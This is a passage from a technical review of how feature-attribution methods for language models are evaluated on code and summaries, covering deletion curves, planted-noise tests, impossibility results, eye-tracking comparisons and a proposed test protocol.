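Monteiro Paes and colleagues used such curves to evaluate MExGen, their method for explaining summaries and answers based on a document. MExGen scores whole sentences first, then divides the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. One version uses leave-one-out, and another, C-LIME, removes a few parts of the input at a time and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. A third, L-SHAP, computes Shapley values within a small neighborhood of each part. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, from the SHAP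 library, and gave PartitionSHAP at least as many model calls. The table shows the area under the curve for the first 20 percent of tokens deleted, in four of the eight combinations of model and data. Within a row, higher is better.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Short news summaries, Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
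| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

PartitionSHAP did best on the third of these and on none of the other four. Leave-one-out was never more than 2.5 points behind the best version of MExGen, which gives some support for using it when model calls are expensive. But none of the tasks involved code, where deletions do more damage.

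### When the test repeats the method

These results share a weakness with most deletion tests, because both the MExGen scores and the curve used to check them come from deleting text. The first point on the curve, $\text{comp}(1)$, is the drop from deleting the top feature, and leave-one-out puts the feature with the largest drop first. So if the curve counts features rather than tokens, no other method can have a higher first point with the same deletions and payoff, however the model responds to other changes. The same is true of FeatureSHAP with a sampling ratio of 0.

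The metric can be circular too. In the `count_matches` example, CodeBLEU with equal weights fell further when the prompt lost its naming instruction than when it lost "ignore case". A perturbation curve based on CodeBLEU would therefore give a better score to an attribution that ranks the naming instruction higher, while a curve based on whether the programs return the same results would give a better score to one that ranks "ignore case" higher.

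Monteiro Paes and colleagues addressed this second problem by computing scores with one metric and evaluating them with another. Scores usually did best when the metrics matched. But when the test used log probability, C-LIME scores computed with BERTScore beat PartitionSHAP scores computed with log probability, both for DistilBART on short news summaries and for a small question-answering model. That result is harder to dismiss as circular, although the test still relied on deletions. The choice of metric also affected the explanations. On the same news data, rankings based on BERTScore and on log probability had an average correlation of only 0.58.

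They also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which explanations seemed to describe the model better. Participants favored C-LIME over L-SHAP, although the curves showed little difference between the two. They also preferred BERTScore to log probability by 57 percent to 35, although log probability had generally performed best across the automated tests. These answers measure how convincing participants found the explanations, as do the survey ratings that Vitale and colleagues label "faithfulness".

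### Planting irrelevant text

Another kind of test adds something to the input that shouldn't matter and checks whether the attribution gives it a low score. Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words at random places in prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training chat models. They compared TokenSHAP with random scores and with scores from Llama 3, which saw a few examples and then judged each word's importance. The measure was the average score of the original words minus the average score of the inserted ones:

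| Method | Gap between original and inserted words |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.017 |
| Llama 3's judgment | 0.019 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.033 |

TokenSHAP had the largest gap, but random scores produced a gap of 0.017, about half as large, without any knowledge of the model. Random scores contain no information about which words are new, so their expected gap within any one prompt is zero. The 0.017 could be chance, or it could come from pooling prompts of different lengths. If each prompt's scores sum to one, words in long prompts score lower, and if long prompts contain more of the inserted words, those words will score lower on average even when the scores are random.

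Horovicz and Goldshmidt also don't report checking whether the inserted words changed the model's response. A stray word sometimes changes it, and then a low score for that word is wrong.

Vitale and colleagues added that check. In their first setting, they inserted a nonsense sentence, such as one about zebras that navigate caves by sonar, into a prompt or a function. GPT had written a pool of 20 such sentences, and the researchers made sure none contained an instruction. In the second setting, they inserted a feature from another item in the same dataset, so a prompt about strings might gain a requirement to implement binary search. Each inserted feature was about as long as the existing ones and was placed at a random position. The prompts came from BigCodeBench, and the functions came from a cleaned set of 846 Python functions in CodeSearchNet, a collection of code with descriptions.

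They kept a case only if the model's output with the inserted feature was identical, character for character, to its output without it. They also dropped inputs with more than 12 features. The noise score is the share of the attribution that goes to the inserted feature. For TokenSHAP, they added up the scores of its tokens. These are the mean noise scores for nonsense sentences:

| Task and model | Cases kept | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | Random |
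|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 245 | 0.011 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| Generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 395 | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.161 |
| Generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 341 | 0.010 | 0.054 | 0.167 |
| Generation, GPT-4.1-nano | 127 | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.180 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 159 | 0.049 | 0.070 | 0.173 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 284 | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.194 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 203 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.194 |
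| Summaries, GPT-4.1-nano | 217 | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.181 |

FeatureSHAP's median was 0 in every row. TokenSHAP's median was also 0 for the 7B and 32B models on both tasks, and between 0.01 and 0.07 elsewhere. All the differences from FeatureSHAP were statistically significant. The random baseline mostly reflects the number of features, because a random share among six features averages one sixth, or 0.167.

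The second setting added another baseline, in which GPT-5-mini read the prompt, the output and the list of features and assigned the scores itself:

| Task and model | Cases kept | FeatureSHAP | GPT-5-mini | TokenSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 114 | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.067 | 0.157 |
| Generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 210 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.096 | 0.170 |
| Generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 145 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.098 | 0.146 |
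| Generation, GPT-4.1-nano | 54 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.107 | 0.163 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 119 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.163 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 186 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.180 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 143 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.166 |
| Summaries, GPT-4.1-nano | 148 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.123 | 0.190 |

FeatureSHAP's medians were again all 0. Vitale and colleagues conclude that FeatureSHAP reliably gives irrelevant features negligible scores. The results support this conclusion for the cases they kept, but how much credit the method deserves depends on how the software calculated the scores.

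### What the filter guarantees

If the software used leave-one-out, as a sampling ratio of 0 implies, it scores the inserted sentence by deleting it and running the model on the original prompt. The filter has already confirmed that this prompt gives the same output as the noisy one. If the model is repeatable, the payoff without the sentence is therefore 1, the highest possible value, and the sentence gets the lowest raw score of any feature.

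When a sentence Z is added to the sorting request, the payoffs for T, I and D are the same as before, and removing Z changes nothing.

| Feature | Payoff when removed | Raw score | After shifting | After clipping | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.2 | 0.67 | 67% | 100% | 50% |
| I | 0.8 | −0.13 | 17% | 0% | 10% |
| D | 0.8 | −0.13 | 17% | 0% | 10% |
| Z | 1.0 | −0.40 | 0% | 0% | 30% |

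Shifting and clipping both give Z exactly zero for any prompt that passed the filter, as long as at least one deletion changed the output. The zero comes from the same model call that the filter used to select the prompt. Taking absolute values would give Z a large share, so FeatureSHAP's zero medians make it unlikely that the software normalizes this way.

The table also shows that adding Z changes the other shifted scores. Without Z, shifting gave the task 100 percent and the two instructions nothing. With Z, the instructions get 17 percent each, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. The irrelevant sentence now has the lowest score, so shifting no longer reduces the instructions' scores to zero. Under the Shapley formula, adding a null player leaves every other score unchanged. The shifted scores are therefore more accurate in the noise test than when a developer runs the tool on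 an ordinary prompt without the added sentence.

In this case, a method could get a perfect noise score of 0 without showing which requirement mattered most. It would only need to delete each feature once, give zero to any feature whose deletion leaves the output unchanged, and could give the rest random numbers.

FeatureSHAP's means were slightly above zero, so the guarantee failed in a minority of cases. With a median of 0 and a mean of 0.011, for example, one case in ten might have a noise score of about 0.11. The most likely cause is that the model didn't always produce the same output for the same prompt. Choosing the most likely token at every step doesn't ensure identical text, especially with a model behind an online service, and GPT-4.1-nano had FeatureSHAP's highest means for code generation. Another possibility is that the software divided the noisy prompt again and put the boundaries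 in different places. If either explanation is right, the small nonzero scores reflect the stability of the set-up more than the faithfulness of the attribution.

### What an exact calculation would show

Vitale and colleagues set the 12-feature limit because exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, which suggests that they may have computed exact values for this test. If they did, the filter guarantees much less, because it covers only the comparison in which all the other features are present. That comparison has a weight of one seventh when there are seven features in total. The rest of the score would come from shorter prompts, where the inserted text might well matter, so low noise scores would be a real finding about the model.

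But zero would no longer always be the correct score for an irrelevant feature. For example, Z could be a requirement from another prompt, such as "return a list of unique words". When the sorting task is present, adding Z doesn't change the output. When the task is missing, adding Z makes the model produce a function instead of a request for instructions, and the payoff rises by 0.1. Z comes before the task in half of all orders, so its exact Shapley value is 0.05, or 5.6 percent of the total. That would be a worse noise score than any of FeatureSHAP's averages, although the calculation contains no error. Vitale and colleagues call low scores for irrelevant features necessary but not sufficient for correct attributions, but this example shows that they aren't strictly necessary with exact Shapley values.

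Most of the published details, including the small number of runs in the resource measurements, suggest that the scores come from leave-one-out rather than exact Shapley values. The zero medians are also consistent with leave-one-out, but exact values could produce them if the inserted feature usually had the lowest score and the software shifted that score to zero. Publishing the raw scores and the number of model calls per case would show which method was used.

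### Why TokenSHAP does worse, and which cases survive

The filter ensures that deleting the whole inserted sentence has no effect on the output. FeatureSHAP deletes the whole sentence, but TokenSHAP deletes one token at a time and leaves the rest in place. Nobody checked that the model gives the same output for these incomplete sentences. If deleting a token changes a variable name in the generated code, that token gets some credit. These small errors can't cancel, because a changed output can only be less similar to the original. For example, if each token in a 12-token sentence has a normalized score of 0.004, the sentence has a noise score of 0.048, which is close to several of TokenSHAP's averages.

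This is partly a drawback of token-level scoring, since developers would see the same scattered credit. But the comparison can't show how much of FeatureSHAP's lead comes from better attribution and how much from the filter. A fairer version would also require the output to stay the same when any single inserted token is missing, or would run TokenSHAP's procedure with the sentence as one feature. If both methods used the same payoff, the second option would make them nearly identical.

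The filter also discards most of the data. Of BigCodeBench's 1,140 prompts, 127 (11 percent) remained for GPT-4.1-nano when the added features were nonsense sentences, and 54 (5 percent) when they came from other prompts. The limit of 12 features removed only about 13 percent of the prompts. For roughly seven out of eight of the remaining prompts, GPT-4.1-nano's code differed after a nonsense sentence was added. Some of those differences were probably trivial, such as a reworded comment, and some would have appeared on a second run of the same prompt.

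The cases kept for the test are probably the easy ones, in which the model is confident and the output is short. The discarded cases would be a better test, because if a sentence about zebras changes the generated code, a faithful attribution should give that sentence some credit, and more when the change is larger. A method that always gives obviously irrelevant text a score of zero passes the published test but would fail on the discarded cases.

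### A language model that only guesses

GPT-5-mini's scoring comes close to being such a method, because GPT-5-mini never ran the model it was supposed to explain. Given the same prompt, output and features, it would have no way to determine whether a 3B model or a 32B model had written the code. Its scores can therefore match a particular model's dependence only by coincidence.

GPT-5-mini still did well, with a lower mean noise score than FeatureSHAP in three of the eight settings. In two of these, code generation with GPT-4.1-nano and summaries with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the difference was not statistically significant. In the third, summaries with GPT-4.1-nano, the test favored FeatureSHAP despite its higher mean, because its scores were more often exactly zero but occasionally large. FeatureSHAP was significantly better in the other five settings. GPT-5-mini's median was usually 0.01 or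 0.02, and a language model may write small round numbers like these for input it treats as irrelevant. If the scores were shown as shades of color, a developer would hardly be able to tell these values from zero.

Vitale and colleagues recognize that GPT-5-mini can spot an inserted feature because it doesn't fit its surroundings. They argue that FeatureSHAP is preferable because its scores come from the responses of the model being explained. That is a good argument for the procedure, but the test can't be evidence that the scores are faithful, since a method with no access to that model does nearly as well.

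Deletion curves are somewhat better at exposing guesses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked two language models to rank the parts of an article by their importance to the summary each had just written. For the smaller model, Granite-3.3-8B, MExGen with access to log probabilities had about twice the area under the curve of the model's own ranking. With DeepSeek-V3, leave-one-out scored 12.3 on short news summaries and the model's own ranking scored 10.5. On longer summaries, both scored 13.5. A capable model can evidently guess which sentences matter in a news story, perhaps because the summary repeats them. Guessing may be just as easy for a prompt whose requirements are all visible in the generated code, so an informative test needs prompts where a sensible guess would be wrong.

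### Agreement between methods is not evidence

A developer who can't easily verify an attribution might run a second method and trust the result if the two agree. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found that such agreement can mislead. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, into thousands of features that are each meant to have one meaning. They trained small classifiers to recognize positive and negative movie reviews from these features, and used SHAP and two gradient-based methods to score the features' importance to the classifiers.

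The researchers then switched features off or turned them up inside GPT-2 and measured how its preference for the next word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. For the classifier with a hidden layer, the three attribution methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effect from turning features up. SHAP's scores had no significant correlation with the direction of the effect.

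The design makes a low correlation more likely, because the scores explained the classifiers while the interventions tested GPT-2, and a classifier can rely on a feature that GPT-2 doesn't use. The result also covers only one small model and one task. The warning still applies to code, because FeatureSHAP, TokenSHAP and MExGen all delete text. If deleting a line breaks a function in a way unrelated to the original summary, all three methods may score that line too high.

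A second experiment is closer to the question of missing requirements. Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 pairs of sentences, adding a clause that expressed a feeling in some pairs and deleting the one word that did in others. They then checked whether attributions for the edited sentence ranked the features whose activity had changed above randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 being chance and 1 a perfect ranking. SHAP scored 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction after 77 percent of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, none of which changes enough to stand out.

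### What the scores cannot determine

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a broad range of models, scores that satisfy efficiency and linearity can't reliably show how a model responds to changes near the input, however carefully they are calculated. The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the input.

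The proof treats an attribution as the evidence in a statistical test. A user wants to know which of two behaviors a model has, for example whether raising a feature leaves the output alone or changes it. The user applies some rule to the scores and decides. Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first behavior is true, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance when the second is true. For every possible rule,

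$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin toss already scores 0.5 on each. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary over an interval around its current value, that the baseline includes values outside that interval, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behavior inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are usually rich enough.

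Four models with a single input show why it holds. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0, so by efficiency, the score must equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Each model's output follows straight lines between the points in the table.

| Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score | Just below 1, the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | rises |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | stays flat |
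| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | falls |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | falls |

Three models have the same score but behave differently near the input. The fourth has a score of zero, yet it is sensitive to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' measured survival. This may be true, but the scores alone are not enough to show it.

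The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying features to which the output was sensitive. Methods that use only the model's behavior near the input could do better on simple tables, but on images none of the methods did much better than chance.

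The theorem doesn't transfer directly to FeatureSHAP, whose features are either present or absent. It doesn't cover leave-one-out at all, because leave-one-out violates efficiency. But a Shapley value can similarly fail to show the effect of deleting a feature. In the previous section's games with redundant and complementary features, the Shapley values were the same although the deletions had opposite effects.

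A Shapley value of zero also doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. Suppose the payoff is 0.3 for the empty prompt, 0.1 with only feature *a*, 0.8 with only feature *b*, and 1.0 with both. Adding *a* first lowers the payoff by 0.2, and adding it second raises it by 0.2, so its Shapley value is zero. But deleting *a* from the full prompt still lowers the payoff by 0.2. FeatureSHAP only removes requirements, so its scores don't show what would happen if the developer reworded one.

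Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times. A developer who wants to know whether the code would still ignore case without the instruction to do so can test this directly by removing the instruction, generating the function several times, and running each version on file names with mixed capitals. An attribution is most useful before this step, when there are a dozen requirements and it isn't obvious which to test first.

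### A test protocol for code tasks

A test of an attribution tool on code could combine the methods that worked in these studies. The protocol proposed below is meant to address their weaknesses, and no published study has yet run all of it.

1. Choose the prompts before running the tool, and report results for all of them. If some cases have to be left out, give the number and the reason.
2. Run each unaltered prompt several times. The differences between these outputs are the noise floor, and a smaller effect doesn't count as a change.
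3. Measure changes with something other than the tool's own payoff. For code, the share of test inputs on which two programs return the same result is a good choice. For summaries, use a similarity model that the tool didn't use.
4. Write two new edits for each feature. One rewords the requirement without changing it, and the other replaces it with neutral text. In source code, a replacement has to parse and has to define any names that later lines need. If rewording changes the output as much as replacing does, the model is reacting to the phrasing, and the score says little about the requirement.
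5. Write down the predicted effect of each replacement before running it. Afterwards, compute the average error and, within each prompt, the correlation between predicted and observed effects. When the new metric has a different scale, fit the conversion on a separate set of prompts.
6. Plant two extra features, one at a time. The first should be irrelevant, such as a sentence about zebras. The second should have an effect that is easy to verify, such as "call the function `sort_zebras`". Keep the cases in which the irrelevant sentence changes the output, and check whether its score rises with the size of the change.
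7. State one requirement twice in some prompts, and delete the copies separately and together. A tool that gives both copies zero should come with a warning against deleting low-scoring text.
8. Score the same features with simple alternatives: random numbers, the length of each feature, leave-one-out drops, and a language model that sees the prompt and output but can't run the explained model. A Shapley attribution earns its extra cost only if it predicts the new edits better than these do.
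9. Repeat the test when the model changes. Two models with the same accuracy can depend on different parts of a prompt, so a result for one version doesn't carry over to the next.

Running this test on a small model takes little time or money. With 100 prompts, seven features per prompt, two edits per feature and three outputs per edit, steps 4 and 5 take 4,200 model runs. At the average time and price per run that Vitale and colleagues measured for TokenSHAP with GPT-4.1-nano, that is about 25 minutes and less than 50 cents, excluding running the generated code. Writing the 1,400 edits takes much longer. A language model could draft them, but a person should check a sample, because a replacement that accidentally keeps the requirement would make a faithful score look wrong.

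## Comparing the model's focus with a programmer's

Several groups have compared attributions with the parts of a prompt or function that programmers concentrate on. Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, reasoned that if large models learn to rely on the same code as people, one could describe a model's behavior in human terms. Kou and colleagues asked whether models pick up the meaning of a task description or only its surface patterns. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) says that if models and people understand code alike, models could take over more code review and documentation and even stand in for participants in some studies, but otherwise code that suits a model may confuse the people who maintain it.

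These are good reasons to compare models with people. The comparison is much less useful for checking an attribution.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose someone once added a comment to `total_size`, and the comment is wrong:

```python
def total_size(paths):
    # Return the number of files.
    sizes = [os.path.getsize(p) for p in paths]
    return sum(sizes)
```

A model summarizes the function as "Returns the number of files", and replacing the comment changes the summary far more than replacing either statement. A programmer reads the statements and glances at the comment. The numbers below are invented shares, in percent:

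| Line | Model's real dependence | Programmer's gaze | Attribution A | Attribution B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | 70 | 20 | 70 | 15 |
| `sizes = ...` | 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| `return ...` | 20 | 30 | 20 | 35 |

Attribution A is exactly right about the model, but it ranks the lines in the reverse of the programmer's order. Researchers who chose between the two attributions by their agreement with people would choose B, because it ranks the lines just as the programmer does, even though it doesn't show why the summary is wrong.

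Comparing attributions with people doesn't directly measure whether the attribution is faithful, or whether the model itself depends on the code that people focus on. Let $r_{AD}$ be the correlation between the attribution and the real dependence, and $r_{AH}$ the correlation between the attribution and human focus. The correlation between the model's dependence and human focus can then lie anywhere in the range

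$$r_{AD}\,r_{AH}\;\pm\;\sqrt{(1-r_{AD}^2)(1-r_{AH}^2)}$$

If an attribution correlates at 0.7 with the model's real dependence on its input and at 0 with a programmer's gaze, the model's dependence could still correlate with gaze at anything from −0.71 to 0.71. Only a nearly perfect attribution would narrow this range enough to show whether the model's focus matches the programmer's, so the attribution's faithfulness has to be tested first, without relying on gaze.

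Researchers often favor attribution methods whose results match where programmers focus. Kou and colleagues advise developers to try one method first because it matched people best, and later studies have cited such matches as a reason to trust methods that alter the input.

### Eye-tracking and SHAP scores

Li and colleagues used recordings of 27 programmers who read Java methods and wrote a summary of each. Each participant summarized 24 or 25 methods, which gave 671 recordings, about ten for each of the 68 methods analyzed. The researchers used a parser to divide the methods into syntax-tree tokens, such as variable names and strings, and ignored brackets and semicolons. For each token, they averaged the number and duration of fixations, which are moments of 100 to 300 milliseconds when the eye rests on one spot.

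*EyeLayer* (2026) traces the practice of inferring thought from fixations to Just and Carpenter's psychological research on reading. Fixations indicate effort, which is not quite the same as importance. A programmer may look at a cryptic expression for a long time even if it contributes little to the summary. *EyeMulator* (2025) also reports that programmers repeatedly look back and forth between declarations, parameters and control flow, so a name may collect fixations simply because the reader keeps checking it.

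For the models' side, Li and colleagues used the SHAP library with teacher forcing, which scores how each input token affects the probability of each word in the summary. They added up the absolute scores:

$$v_i=\sum_{o}|v_{(i,o)}|$$

Here $v_{(i,o)}$ is the effect of input token $i$ on output token $o$. A syntax-tree token that consisted of several model tokens received the average of their values. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, StarCoder, Code Llama and NeuralCodeSum, a small model built for summarizing code. The paper counts six models because it includes GPT-3.5 a second time, with two human-written summaries in its prompt as examples.

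They then computed a rank correlation for each pair of sources on each method:

| Comparison | Methods with a significant correlation | Mean correlation in those methods |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' gaze and a model | at most 22% | −0.33 to 0.01 |
| Two models | 85% | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Fixation duration and fixation count | 100% | 0.88 |

Giving GPT-3.5 human-written examples did not bring its scores closer to people's gaze. The models relied more than people did on comments, return values, literals and assignments, and less on method calls and on names defined outside the method.

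The negative means in the table are easy to misread because they cover only the methods in which the correlation was significant, and a correlation near zero can't be significant. The threshold for significance is about ±0.44 in a method with 20 tokens and ±0.28 in one with 50. Li and colleagues note that the significant values were mostly around 0.5 or −0.5. If three methods have a correlation of 0.5 and five have −0.5, the mean is −0.125, which looks like a weak negative relationship even though none of the eight methods has one. An average over all 68 methods would have been more informative.

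The correlation was significant in 15 of the 68 methods (22 percent), while chance alone should produce about three. Gaze and scores may therefore be related in some methods, although the direction varies. The excess may also be spurious, because neighboring tokens tend to have similar gaze and similar scores, which makes significant results more common than the standard test assumes.

Li and colleagues also tested whether summaries, as rated by one expert, were better when the model's scores matched people's gaze. The correlations with alignment were −0.13 for accuracy, 0.13 for completeness, 0.02 for conciseness and −0.07 for readability, and none was significant. This analysis again used only the significant cases, which, judging from the reported p-values, were about 48 of the 408 possible combinations of model and method. With so few, a correlation of 0.2 would probably not have been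 significant, so the result rules out a strong link with quality but not a modest one.

### Three readings, and a fourth

Li and colleagues offer three interpretations of the mismatch. SHAP may be the wrong way to measure what these models rely on. Measuring it may require access to a model's internal workings. Or models may process code differently from people when they summarize it.

Any of these would produce the mismatch, so the mismatch isn't evidence for one over another. There are separate reasons to doubt the SHAP scores, such as the damage that deleting tokens does to a function. But Li and colleagues suggest looking for other methods with "better alignment with human attention", and that criterion would favor attribution B in the example above.

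A fourth possibility is that gaze is too variable to serve as a standard. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, measured how well programmers' gaze agrees with one another's. The rank correlations were 0.38 and 0.46 in two studies of people summarizing Java, and 0.29 in a study of people looking for bugs in C. A model that read exactly like a programmer might therefore reach a correlation of only about 0.4 with an individual programmer. Li and colleagues averaged over about ten people per method, which removes some of the noise and should make a higher correlation possible. But they don't report how well one group of programmers would match another. The correlation of 0.88 between fixation duration and fixation count compares two measurements of the same eye movements, so it doesn't measure agreement between programmers.

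### The model or its surrogate

The SHAP scores have another problem. When a model returns only text, the SHAP library needs a second "similarity model" to approximate the probabilities. Li and colleagues write that they treated every model as a black-box function, but they don't name a similarity model.

A worked example in the SHAP documentation gives an idea of how much this matters. It explains one news summary by the model DistilBART twice, once with direct access to the probabilities and once as if DistilBART returned only text. These are some of the scores for the first word of the summary, "New":

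| Passage in the article | Direct access | Through a similarity model |
|---|---|---|
| "succeeding deposed David Pickering..." | 1.057 | 0.263 |
| "Former Wales and British and Irish Lions fly-half..." | 0.920 | 0.249 |
| "WRU chairman on Tuesday 21 October," | 0.827 | 0.114 |
| "Centre Roberts and flanker Lydiate joined Racing..." | −0.015 and 0.029, in two parts | 0.332 |

The summary begins "New Welsh Rugby Union chairman Gareth Davies", so the direct scores make sense. With the similarity model, the top passage is about three players' moves to a French club, and it had scored almost nothing before. The comparison is imperfect because the second run also replaced missing text with "..." instead of the default. Still, DistilBART served as its own similarity model, which should be a favorable case.

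Li and colleagues attribute the strong agreement between their six models to the fact that all six are Transformers, the standard design for language models. If they used one similarity model throughout, that shared component could also explain some of the agreement. The two explanations have not been separated, and rerunning StarCoder and Code Llama with direct access to their probabilities would be a simple way to start.

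### Labeled keywords in task descriptions

Kou and colleagues studied code generation, using manual labels instead of eye tracking. Two of the researchers, each with more than five years of Python experience, marked the essential words in 1,138 task descriptions from the HumanEval and MBPP collections. On average, they marked seven words in a description of about 30. Nearly half of the marked words described properties, such as "first" or "all", and most of the rest named operations or conditions.

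The two labelers first marked 20 descriptions independently. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After they agreed on categories of keywords, kappa was 0.72 on the rest of HumanEval and 0.73 on MBPP. A third researcher labeled HumanEval separately, and the agreement among all three was 0.64. These values are respectable, but programmers who hadn't settled on a shared standard, as the labelers had, would probably agree less.

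The six models were GPT-4 and five open models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters. Kou and colleagues computed scores with twelve methods. Six used the models' internal attention weights and four used gradients, which measure sensitivity to tiny changes in the input. The other two altered the prompt. SHAP deleted tokens, while BERT masking, a form of leave-one-out, replaced one token at a time with a word predicted by another model, then compared the old and new code.

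To compare the scores with the labels, they took the 5, 10 or 20 highest-scoring tokens. F1 combines the share of these tokens that people had marked (precision) with the share of marked words that the method found (recall). Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance. These are averages over the five open models for one method of each kind and both perturbation methods:

| Method | F1, top 5 | Alpha, top 5 | F1, top 10 | Alpha, top 10 |
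|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7% | 0.27 | 51.4% | 0.26 |
| Gradients times input, during generation | 38.3% | 0.22 | 47.9% | 0.31 |
| Attention weights, last layer, during generation | 30.9% | 0.10 | 47.2% | 0.27 |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 0.11 | 41.5% | 0.18 |

Kou and colleagues conclude that the models' focus is consistently misaligned with programmers'. They give an upper limit of 0.3 for alpha, but this applies to BERT masking. Some other combinations of model and method scored higher, up to 0.48 for CodeParrot with attention weights from the last layer, though this is still well below the agreement between the labelers.

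The results for the top 20 tokens contribute little to this conclusion. If a description has seven marked words, even a perfect ranking has a precision of 7 in 20 and an F1 of about 52 percent. BERT masking averaged 52.1 percent, and every other method was within about four points of it.

For CodeGen, the precision of SHAP was 33.0 percent for the top 5 tokens, 32.9 for the top 10 and 33.0 for the top 20. The top 20 included 87 percent of the keywords, so in most tasks they covered nearly the whole description. The five highest-scoring tokens were thus no more likely to be keywords than the rest, which is what a random ranking would produce. With BERT masking, precision fell from 51.8 to 36.8 percent as the list grew, as it would if keywords tended to rank first.

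This could mean that CodeGen doesn't depend on keywords, but BERT masking suggests that it does, and the SHAP set-up makes its result less certain. Kou and colleagues allowed only 50 altered prompts per explanation, which is few for a 30-word description. They also added up positive and negative effects on different output tokens, so a word that made some tokens more likely and others less likely could get a score near zero. Li and colleagues avoided this by using absolute values.

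The results for GPT-4 depended heavily on the choice of method. With BERT masking and the top 5 tokens, its alpha was 0.04, the lowest of the six models. Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may have developed a different way of reasoning. But with SHAP, GPT-4 had the highest F1 of the six for both the top 5 and the top 10. Another possible explanation for the low alpha is that a capable model can guess the original request after one word has changed. Most replacements would then leave the code nearly the same, and the ranking would be mostly noise.

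Closer agreement with people did not mean greater ability, either. CodeParrot had the highest alpha in the study but solved 3.6 percent of the tasks on its first attempt, compared with 67 percent for GPT-4.

### Do missed keywords explain errors?

Kou and colleagues then examined 211 wrong solutions, 172 from CodeGen and 39 from GPT-4, to see whether the BERT masking scores could account for them. They found an explanation for 57, or 27 percent:

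| Pattern | Errors |
|---|---|
| A condition had low scores | 6 |
| A descriptive word had a low score | 13 |
| An operation had a low score | 6 |
| A data type had a low score | 7 |
| The right word had a high score, but the code misinterpreted it | 25 |

In one case, the task was to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. The words "followed by zero or more" had low scores, and CodeGen's function accepted only strings that contained "ab". In another, the task was to compute the nth Bell number, a quantity from combinatorics. The word "bell" had a high score, but CodeGen wrote a function for factorials.

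The Bell number case is in the largest group, in which the scores matched the programmers' labels but the code was still wrong. Low scores for important words account for the other 32 errors, or 15 percent of the sample. The patterns also fit a much larger share of errors from CodeGen, the weaker model (54 of 172), than from GPT-4 (3 of 39).

Even the 15 percent is hard to interpret, because Kou and colleagues examined only wrong solutions. With CodeGen, the ten highest-scoring tokens contained about 69 percent of the marked words, so in many tasks at least one marked word must have fallen outside the top ten, presumably including some tasks that CodeGen solved. If missed conditions are as common among correct solutions, they don't explain the errors. A more direct test would be to rephrase the neglected condition to raise its influence and see whether the new code handles it.

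### CodeQ and greedy rationales

*Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* presents CodeQ, a method that looks for a rationale, a small set of earlier tokens that is enough for the model to predict the next one. It doesn't use Shapley values. The search starts with no context and repeatedly adds the token that most raises the probability of the model's original prediction, until the model makes that prediction again. In the paper's example, the rationale for "else" includes "if", "self" and an equals sign, but also "Python" and a line break.

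CodeQ's search follows a single greedy order, so it treats repetition differently from a Shapley value. If two tokens carry the same information, the first one chosen may leave nothing for the other to add, so the rationale contains only one of them. Deleting tokens can also produce inputs unlike those a model was trained on. The researchers addressed this by first training the models further on text with randomly missing tokens, so the explanations describe the retrained models rather than the originals.

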